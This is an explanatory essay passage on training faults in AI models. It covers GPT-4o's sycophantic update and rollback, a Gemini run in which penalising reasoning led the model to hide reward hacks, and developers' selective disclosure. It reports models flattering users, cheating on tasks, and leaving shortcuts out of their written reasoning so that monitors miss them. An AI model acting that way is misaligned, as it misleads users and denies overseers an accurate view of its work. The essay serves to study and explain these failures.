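### The sycophantic GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a different fault by restoring an older model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

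The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen without a fault in the primary reward. Suppose that signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. Training on the primary signal alone discourages flattery. If the ratings get 40% of the weight, the difference becomes

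0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

and training now slightly favours flattery. The change of sign comes at a weight of 37.5%. An auditor who examined only the primary reward model would find nothing wrong with it, so an audit also has to cover the combined score that the policy and any critic learn from.

OpenAI's testing before the release did not reveal the problem. The automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on that result. The user test was a weak check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well on the test.

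Restoring the earlier model removed whatever the update had taught, including any outdated value estimates, so it doesn't show whether the flattery would have persisted under a corrected reward. To find out, OpenAI would have had to keep training the sycophantic model on that reward. The restoration is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from an earlier policy was more reliable than continuing from an over-trained one. It was also easier than it would have been with the goblins, because the sycophancy was noticed within days of a single update. The goblins had built up over several releases, and going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have lost months of other improvements.

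### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

OpenAI's employees and users could see the goblins and the flattery in the responses. Shortcuts in programming and similar tasks are harder to spot, so developers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

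*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from Google's report. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase is also a fair measure of the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the beginning would correspond to these numbers:

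| | Beginning of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled, while the number of openly discussed hacks fell by about a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, so the model may have still mentioned most of its hacks but in fewer words.

Unlike OpenAI's accounts, this case includes a comparison: in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% increase, because hacking often becomes more common during training anyway.

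Such a penalty can backfire because it applies only when the model mentions the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the penalty subtracts 0.9 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions now earns 0.1, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1, however large the penalty is. Training can lead the model to make honest attempts or to stop mentioning the shortcut, and in this example the model earns more by not mentioning it.

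A developer who judged this run by the model's words would have wrongly concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The same mistake is possible after any correction that affects the reasoning, even indirectly. To tell whether a correction has worked, developers need to check the solutions themselves, as Beigi and colleagues did with a complete test suite. Reading the reasoning still helps developers understand a hack once they have found it.

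Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the incident as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, according to passages from the safety report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That policy protects against direct pressure, but models may already differ in how well they can control their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

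Anthropic has made a mistake similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an accident that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood argues that the accident significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

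### What developers choose to publish

These accounts cover only faults that a developer noticed, explained and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such faults are. Outside attention can influence the choice to publish, and developers might not disclose faults that attract less of it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the instruction about goblins in Codex before OpenAI explained it, and suggests that the resulting discussion prompted the explanation.

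Reports also vary in detail, even about the same incident. OpenAI's first post about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the second post, which described the missed warnings and named an additional reward signal that the first post had not mentioned.

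Longer reports can also be selective. Google's report on Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that it switches between two older Gemini models as the baseline, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He considers the section on sycophancy the clearest case.

Outside tests avoid some of this selection because the developer doesn't choose which results are reported. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan that measures how often released models cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates in double figures. The benchmark measures only behaviour after training, so it can't distinguish whether a low rate comes from a sound reward, a later correction or training that suppressed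 a habit without removing it.

Tracing that behaviour to its cause requires data from training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such a measurement might separate the Nerdy reward's effect on the goblins from the effects of other rewards in the same run. OpenAI would have to supply the training records or make the measurement itself.
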